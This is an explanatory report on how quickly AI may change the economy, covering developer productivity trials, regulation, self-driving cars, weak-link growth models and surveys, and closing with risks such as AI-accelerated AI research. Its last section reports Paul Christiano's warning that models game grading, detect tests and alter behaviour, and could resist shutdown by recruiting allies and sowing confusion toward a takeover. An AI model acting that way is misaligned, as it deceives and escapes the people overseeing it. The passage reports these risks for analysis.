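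That result is now dated, since it describes tools from February to June 2025, and it covers only people who knew their projects extremely well. Its most lasting lesson is that workers can badly misjudge their own speed, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask them about it. METR (2026) has since run such a survey itself, and describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

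METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial completed tasks in an estimated 18 per cent less time, and the 47 new developers in an estimated 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the confidence intervals ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

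METR considered the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that forbade AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

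Withholding tasks from a trial could hide much of the time AI saves. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three, for an overall saving of 27.5 per cent. If the developer withholds those three, the trial measures a saving of only 5 per cent. Similar withholding may have affected even the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

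*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) is an outside analysis meant to correct for the missing work. It found speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the context, compared with about 6 per cent in the trial as a whole. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured large speed-ups, so the upper figures are not best guesses.

Time was hard to measure in the trial once developers used agents, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. AI also changed which tasks they chose and how many tests and documents they wrote. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its trial is only very weak evidence of how much faster. Both trials predate GPT-6 and the other leading models of late 2026.

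### Licences, liability and approval

A software firm can let an AI agent work alone if it is satisfied with the agent's results, but in medicine and law, rules often reserve the final decision for a licensed person. A doctor who needs five minutes to check each treatment plan can approve at most 96 in an eight-hour day, however many the AI writes.

Licensing slows the use of AI for particular decisions more than it slows adoption across a whole sector. In the Census Bureau's latest survey, 25.3 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, almost the same as the national average. Clinics can use AI for notes, billing and appointments without asking permission. They do need permission to let AI prescribe, and some governments have begun to experiment with granting it. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions,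 with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of drug.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statement about refunds. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. An airline can accept the risk of a refund error that costs a few hundred dollars, but a missed cancer can cost millions.

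Unclear liability can keep even a safer system off the market. Suppose insurance against doctors' mistakes costs a hospital $80 per patient, and an AI would halve the harm from mistakes and save $20 of staff time. Its maker has to charge at least $40 per patient to cover claims. If the hospital can drop its old insurance, it saves $100 in exchange for that $40. But if a doctor still has to sign every decision and the old insurance stays in force, the hospital saves only the $20 of staff time, which is less than the AI costs, so it will not buy the system.

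Insurers also have to consider that copies of a model share its faults. One bad update could harm patients in a thousand clinics in the same week, whereas doctors' mistakes are mostly independent of each other.

*Approval* takes time because somebody has to gather evidence, but using a tool without that evidence can be worse. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms, as *Lab vs. Life* describes.

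Approval alone does not lead to use either. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Its maker accepted liability for the results, and doctors gained a billing code for such tests in 2021. Yet in a study of American insurance claims up to mid-2023, Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for it, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes and most should have their eyes checked regularly. Clinics still had to buy a camera, train staff and arrange care for patients who tested positive.

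### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have passed through every stage from demonstration to paid service, and took decades to do it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | A car from Carnegie Mellon University steers itself for 98 per cent of a drive across the United States, while people work the pedals |
| 2005 | Five driverless vehicles complete a 132-mile desert race held by the US military's research agency, DARPA |
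| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Texas |
| 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public near Phoenix, Arizona |
| 2023 | California suspends the permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars drags a pedestrian |
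| 2025 | Waymo starts offering the public freeway rides in three metropolitan areas |
| February 2026 | Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas |

Regulation explains only part of the delay. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars with very few special rules since 2015, but Waymo took another five years to open its service there. Waymo spent most of that time making the cars reliable in rare situations. Some problems appeared only once the cars were in service. For example, Waymo cars returning to a crowded car park at night kept honking at one another.

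Rules mattered more after accidents. California requires separate permits for testing and for public service, and its regulators were able to stop Cruise within weeks of an accident. General Motors, Cruise's owner, gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. Countries are still deciding who is responsible for a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind an authorised vehicle responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, but the government did not expect to bring the full system into force until 2027.

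Proving safety also takes a great deal of driving. If cars travel *N* miles without a death, their true death rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/*N* per mile. American drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with that confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 2,500, about the size of Waymo's in late 2025, could do it in six months at the same pace.

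Less serious crashes are more common, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

After the long wait, Waymo grew quickly, with weekly rides rising from 50,000 in May 2024 to 400,000 in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. Americans make around 200 billion car trips a year, so Waymo's share was about 0.01 per cent. Reaching 10 per cent would take ten more doublings, or almost six years at that pace, and more than 2 million cars.

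## How slow tasks limit economic growth

Even if every firm used AI wherever it worked, the economy might grow only a little faster, because output also depends on work that AI does badly. A hospital with free, instant diagnoses still needs nurses and operating theatres. A *weak link* is a necessary task whose slow progress limits total output, however fast other tasks improve.

The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this kind in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies the idea to computers. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, its average since 1870.

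### A production function with weak links

The most detailed recent model comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (this is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who modelled bottlenecks in research). They describe output with two equations:

Y = Z × [∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

- *Y* is total output and *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done. The integral adds up all the tasks, which the model numbers from 0 to 1.
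- *αᵢ* is the importance of task *i*.
- *Z* is any productivity that affects all tasks at once.
- *Kᵢ* and *Lᵢ* are the capital (machines, software and buildings) and the labour used on the task. *ψₖᵢ* and *ψₗᵢ* are how much of the task a unit of each can do.
- *σ* is the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to the others, buyers use only about 5 per cent less of it relative to the others.

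In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people can completely replace each other within a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation means switching a task from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that replacing one task with another is much harder, so they set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1.

Two equally important tasks are enough to see the effect. With σ at 0.5 and Z at 1, the first equation becomes

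Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

If both tasks start at 1, output is 1. Output rises to 1.82 when Y₁ rises to 10, but only to 1.998 when Y₁ rises to 1,000. Output cannot pass 2 unless Y₂ grows too, however large Y₁ becomes. If σ were 2 instead, raising Y₁ to 1,000 would raise output to 266, because plenty of one task could make up for a shortage of the other.

### The gain from unlimited output

Suppose AI makes some group of tasks unlimited and nothing else changes. The gain depends only on σ and on *s*, the share of all income that those tasks earned beforehand. To derive it, write *r* for (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1, and split the tasks into the group that AI will take over (1) and the rest (0):

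Y^r = α₁Y₁^r + α₀Y₀^r

In competitive markets, each group earns an income share equal to its term divided by the total. The remaining tasks therefore satisfy

α₀Y₀^r = (1 − s)Y^r

As Y₁ grows without limit, Y₁^r shrinks to zero because *r* is negative, and only the second term is left. If Y′ is the new output, then Y′^r = (1 − s)Y^r, and so

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the factor by which output rises.

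| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, at a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, an unlimited supply of that work would raise output by about 19 per cent.

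Most of the gain comes at the end because output depends on the share of tasks not yet automated. With σ at 0.5, halving that share always doubles output, so going from 98 to 99 per cent automation raises output by the same factor as going from zero to 50 per cent. An economy could therefore automate most of its work and still look fairly ordinary, then grow enormously as it automated the last few tasks.

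Everything in the table also depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower still, because those studies include the effect of firms automating more tasks. The share of American income going to computers is further evidence that σ is below 1. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. However, some estimates based on occupations are above 1, and at that level weak links no longer limit output.

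### Workers who change jobs

The formula holds the other tasks fixed, so its results are too low for the long run. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. Suppose cognitive work, other work and capital each earn a third of income, and these people are as good at the other work as those already doing it. The labour available for that work then doubles and, with σ at 0.3, the gain in output rises from 19 to 48 per cent. If investors later doubled the capital stock as well, output would be 2.4 times its original level.

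*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes a similar effect within a single job. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and may do them better. This can raise the worker's pay, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gains within jobs should arrive sooner than gains that require workers to change occupations, because retraining an accountant as an electrician takes much longer than giving a nurse more time with patients.

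### How much past growth came from automation

To find out how automation has affected growth so far, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. There are no official statistics on this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, such as attaching tyres in car production, and to estimate how far each was automated at roughly ten-year intervals. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. On average, 1.7 per cent of the tasks still done by people became automated each year.

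They then split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's income share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at given tasks and any general progress. The estimate starts from the 2.3 per cent a year by which labour became more productive. Automation contributed to that growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, an effect equal to the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 per cent. Subtracting this effect leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent a year. Productivity grew by 1.2 per cent, so machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

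A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so automating a task brings no gain at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. A robot that matches a worker's cost today and improves 3.6 per cent a year faster than the worker will do the same work for half the worker's cost in 20 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

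These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate were half as high, the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation would explain almost none of the growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors, but not a tendency to overstate automation in every answer. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. This is plausible, since machines are often good at what people find hard, but nobody has tested it on these data.

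### Simulating the next decades

For the future, they add a feedback loop. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output. The stock of ideas *Q* grows according to

yearly change in Q = q × R^λ × Q^φ

where *R* is research spending and *q* is a constant. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, a negative value that makes new ideas harder to find as the stock grows.

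They simulate two cases. In the slower case, machines improve at the rate they have in private business since 1950. In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth in the slower case reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster case, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

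Income cannot become infinite in a real economy. The result means that growth in the model keeps accelerating until the equations, which leave out energy, land and raw materials, no longer apply.

The results changed several times during 2026. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that machines had improved 5 points a year faster than people and that weak links would delay explosive growth by about 75 years. The March version lowered the lead to at least 3 points and introduced the faster case. The newest version, from May, uses a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which also reports that growth in the faster case reaches 13 per cent by 2040, compared with almost 10 per cent in the March version. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*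 (2026), the slides for a talk on 1 May, also shows growth in the faster case reaching 13 per cent and then continuing to rise. In the slower case, growth is only about 0.1 points higher than in the March version.

A lower σ makes weak links limit growth more, so the faster growth must come from other changes to the model. Forecasts that change this much within three months are useful for seeing how the parts of the model interact, but not for predicting a date.

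### What decides whether growth explodes

In the March version, a single number, Φ, summarises the strength of the feedback loop:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [θₗ + θₖ × sₖ/(1 − sₖ)]

Here θₖ and θₗ measure how much new ideas improve machines and people, and *sₖ* is capital's long-run share of income. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the slower case and 2.06 in the faster one. With a population growing by 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to long-run growth of 19 per cent a year, though it takes far longer than a century to get there. A Φ of 0.90 would lead to 9 per cent.

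Small changes in the assumptions can therefore push the slower case over the threshold. If AI made ideas somewhat easier to find, so that φ rose from −2 to −1.5, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.14. But crossing the threshold doesn't make an explosion fast. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite:

time = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

With Φ at 1.14 and initial growth of 2 per cent, growth would take about 350 years to explode. In the faster case, with Φ at 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 per cent, it would take about 23 years, or about 40 in the full simulation. Over the next few decades, how quickly machines improve at the tasks people still do matters much more than whether growth explodes in theory.

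### Objections to the slow forecast

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts an early version of the paper as an account of the past but objects that its model contains nothing specific to AI.

One of his objections is that inventors choose what to work on. In the model, each new idea helps machines with all tasks in the same proportions, so the hardest tasks stay hardest. In reality, inventions that improve weak links are the most profitable, so companies would aim their research at them. This would speed up growth. But rising wages for nursing and teaching have provided the same incentive for generations, and no one has found a way to make that work much more productive. Directed research will change this only if AI makes those problems easier to solve as well as more profitable.

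Coey also suggests treating AI as a growing stock of digital workers. The human workforce grows by about 1 per cent a year or less, while the capacity to run agents has recently grown several-fold a year. If digital workers could do the slow tasks, the labour shortage would disappear. However, in the model, machines can already replace people completely in any task they can do, and adding more digital workers does not help with tasks they cannot do, such as lifting a patient. The objection therefore holds only if AI, probably with robots, soon becomes able to do most of the remaining tasks.

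Bayesian Investor makes that claim. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. He thinks his robot forecast explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti. His main evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which he expects to carry over to physical ones. Robots have improved quickly at chores they have practised, but the few thousand humanoids doing paid work are weak support for such an early date.

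Another objection is that AI can improve itself, whereas the model has only one kind of idea. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress in AI research. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which works like population growth. Greater capability raises the limit on what those researchers can achieve without increasing their number. In the paper's model, explosive progress needs both, and each must at least double whenever the total research effort so far doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of human judgement, computing power for experiments or data could weaken the self-improvement loop. Experiments already made up most of the agents' costs when METR tested them on the NanoGPT contest.

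Self-improvement could produce much better AI within a few years, but slow physical tasks could still limit growth for a while. Better AI could also shorten the time needed to design machines for those tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent economic model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The hardest objection to answer is that the simulations rely on past data, which end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work. Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this with their faster case, but that case still relies on the computer industry's past. The opposite risk is that people always expect the newest technology to be different. Electricity, engines and computers each transformed daily life, but none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Perhaps inventions of that size are needed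 to keep growth at 2 per cent.

Long-run growth also depends on whether any essential task will stay human forever. If even 3 per cent of tasks do, growth in the simulations eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) studies an economy in which producing goods generates data that improve machines. Under its conditions, machines eventually do every task, even when doing more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. This result makes a permanent human bottleneck less certain, but doesn't show when the bottleneck would end.

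### The case for explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy examined whether world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether growth could become about ten times faster than today's. Both analyses rely on the fact that an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers.

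Suppose a country doubles its machines but not its workforce. If machines earn 40 per cent of income and σ is 0.5, output rises by only 25 per cent, because the workforce doing the human tasks has not grown. If new ideas also make everything 25 per cent more productive, output rises by 56 per cent. Even then, each machine produces less than before, so further expansion is harder.

Now suppose machines can do every task. Doubling them doubles output, and the same new ideas raise it to 2.5 times the original level. Each machine now produces more than before, and the extra output allows a faster expansion next time.

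The case for explosive growth depends mainly on the assumption that AI and robots can do all, or very nearly all, essential tasks, including research and making more AI and robots. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode if this happened, so the disagreement is mainly about when it will happen. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

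### Acemoglu's low estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used a much simpler method and reached a very different answer. If a task accounts for 2 per cent of spending and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy saves about 0.2 per cent of its spending. Adding up these savings across all tasks gives the total gain in productivity. This result, known as Hulten's theorem, holds for small changes whatever the value of σ.

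Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks and cut their costs by an average of 14 per cent. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points each year.

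The most important assumption is that AI affects few tasks. Even if AI made Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent of tasks free, the gain would be only about 5 per cent with σ at 0.5. His estimates of cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots and are now out of date, and agents can do far more kinds of work than those chatbots. His method is still a good check on claims about current productivity, because it counts only tasks for which people use AI. It is less suited to predicting growth if AI changes how research is done or takes over a large part of the economy.

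### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much changing only the inputs can change the result. The paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, and one of its co-authors is the same Charles Jones. It uses a weak-link model with σ = 0.5 and assumes that AI affects only cognitive work. It does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

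| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

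In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of the work that people did before, and that work earned 18 per cent of all income. The earlier formula gives a gain of 22 per cent if the output of those tasks becomes *unlimited*. Korinek and colleagues get a gain of 32 per cent from a much smaller improvement because many displaced workers find other jobs and the capital stock becomes 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

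That much investment by 2030 is hard to believe. In the model, capital is normally worth 3.5 times yearly output, so the United States would need extra capital worth almost two years of its GDP, or roughly $60 trillion, which is about 60 times the world's yearly capital spending on AI. The extreme scenario is more useful as a picture of what such capable and widely used AI would do than as a possible outcome for 2030.

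The model may also understate later growth. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which increases the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce explosive growth driven by research.

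### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers asked 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI and the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives a median forecast of 2.5 per cent growth a year. The working paper of the same name compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

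The economists reached this figure while expecting AI to keep improving. On average, they gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks and runs partly autonomous laboratories. They gave another 14 per cent to rapid progress, in which AI matches a competent chief executive at running companies and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

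The survey also asked what would happen if that rapid progress occurred. The median economist predicted:

- growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, giving a GDP of $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion;
- a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or 10 million jobs;
- a rise in the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of Americans to 80 per cent by 2050, a level last seen in 1939.

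The economists were very unsure about growth in this case, and their 80 per cent range for 2050 ran from 1.0 to 7.0 per cent a year. They cited slow adoption, work that still needs people, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and the risk of war as reasons for caution. Those who expected faster growth mostly cited scientific breakthroughs.

Under the median forecast, the economy of 2050 is only 25 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, which is surprisingly little for such capable AI. In the weak-link formula, unlimited output in a fifth of the economy would produce that gain if σ is 0.5, or in about 40 per cent of the economy if σ is 0.3. Yet in the rapid scenario, machines can do nearly all household and industrial work by 2030, which leaves twenty years to put them to use. Growth of only 3.5 per cent would require that firms adopt these machines very slowly, that a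 few remaining human tasks hold back everything else, or that wars and political upheaval cancel much of the gain.

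## Effects that do not wait for wide adoption

The slow forecasts concern economic output, but people often infer from them that AI's other effects will be slow too. The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes the world only when somebody uses it.
2. Firms, professions and governments take years to adopt a new technology fully.
3. The size of an effect depends on how many people use the technology.
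4. So AI's large effects will take years to arrive.

The first premise is true almost by definition, and the history of electric motors and self-driving cars supports the second. The third, which usually goes unstated, holds for productivity. If AI saves each user $1,000 a year, 1,000 users save $1 million, and it takes 100 million users to save $100 billion.

A thousand users can be enough to cause great harm. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster with AI. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent, even though 1,000 people are too few to show up in any survey of AI use. The number of users still matters, since with ten users the chance is only 1 per cent.

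### AI research inside the laboratories

An AI developer that uses its own model for research avoids most of the delays that slow adoption elsewhere. It has the model before anyone else, its work already consists largely of code and data that agents can read, and it needs no licence to let an agent edit its training software. If the research succeeds, it produces a better model for the next round.

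Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also says that the company has not reached full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor. Code volume is a weak measure of progress, since agents can easily write more code than a project needs.

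METR measured progress more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. The team mainly used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

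METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-defined tasks. It is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

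In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that research work must have become far more than twice as fast, because AI assistance does not give a company more chips or data. If, for illustration, the pace of progress were proportional to the square root of research work times computing power, doubling the pace with the same computing power would require four times as much research work. Doubling it again would require sixteen times the original amount.

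This is a reason to doubt that the acceleration will simply continue. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year if it kept compounding, but calls this a naive extrapolation. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's work on the expenditure horizon suggests that the cost of experiments could be one, since experiments made up most of the agents' costs there.

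Outsiders have trouble tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. In November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to list its shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

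METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's view almost four months later.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and confirms who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. These flaws belong to the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

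Both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US agencies responsible for cyber policy (ONCD), signals intelligence (NSA) and infrastructure protection (CISA) had also found no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The newer methods, called *post-quantum cryptography* because they were designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses.

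A few researchers at two companies made these discoveries using models that no customer could buy, but organisations all over the world now urgently need to upgrade every vulnerable system. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A small hospital with old equipment will probably need longer. Attackers can also store encrypted messages today and read them once a method of decrypting them becomes available, so a late upgrade does not protect messages already sent.

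In this case slow adoption increases the danger, because it leaves more targets open for longer. But a few users can also help defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives people time to act, and that adversaries could make similar discoveries even if legitimate research slowed down. Neither the companies nor the government reported an attack that used the weaknesses.

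### Breaking one link

Charles Jones draws a general lesson from his growth model: weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. In the earlier example with two equally important tasks, even a thousandfold increase in one of them did not quite double output. Cutting the same task to a tenth of its original level lowers output from 1 to

1 / (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/1) = 0.18

which is a loss of 82 per cent. Someone who wants to improve the economy has to strengthen nearly every link, but someone who wants to damage it may need to break only one. Jones's example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

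An accident in July 2024 gives some idea of the scale. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks suspended some services.

However, most of the computers were working again within about a week. In the equation, the loss is permanent, but real organisations keep backups, switch suppliers and repair what is broken. So damage through a weak link can be sudden but brief. The most worrying cases, such as the escape of a dangerous virus, are exceptions because restoring a backup cannot reverse them.

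### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano formerly led OpenAI's research on *alignment*, making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

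Christiano puts the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. A steady 10 per cent a year would add up to only 27 per cent over three years, but he expects much of the risk to come later.

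If AI keeps speeding up its own development, he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Developers might not be able to control it, partly because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that models are learning to game the grading. Tests may not reveal the problem, because models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

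Delaying or shutting down a powerful system would also be hard. Christiano told Patel that if a developer delayed such a system for safety reasons, someone might well steal or leak it or the techniques behind it. A system that resisted control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes how, if a government tried to shut a system down, it could spread confusion about whether the AI, a company or the government itself was to blame.

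This argument does not require hospitals or factories to adopt AI first. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. Human allies could do some of the physical work that it had no robots to do.

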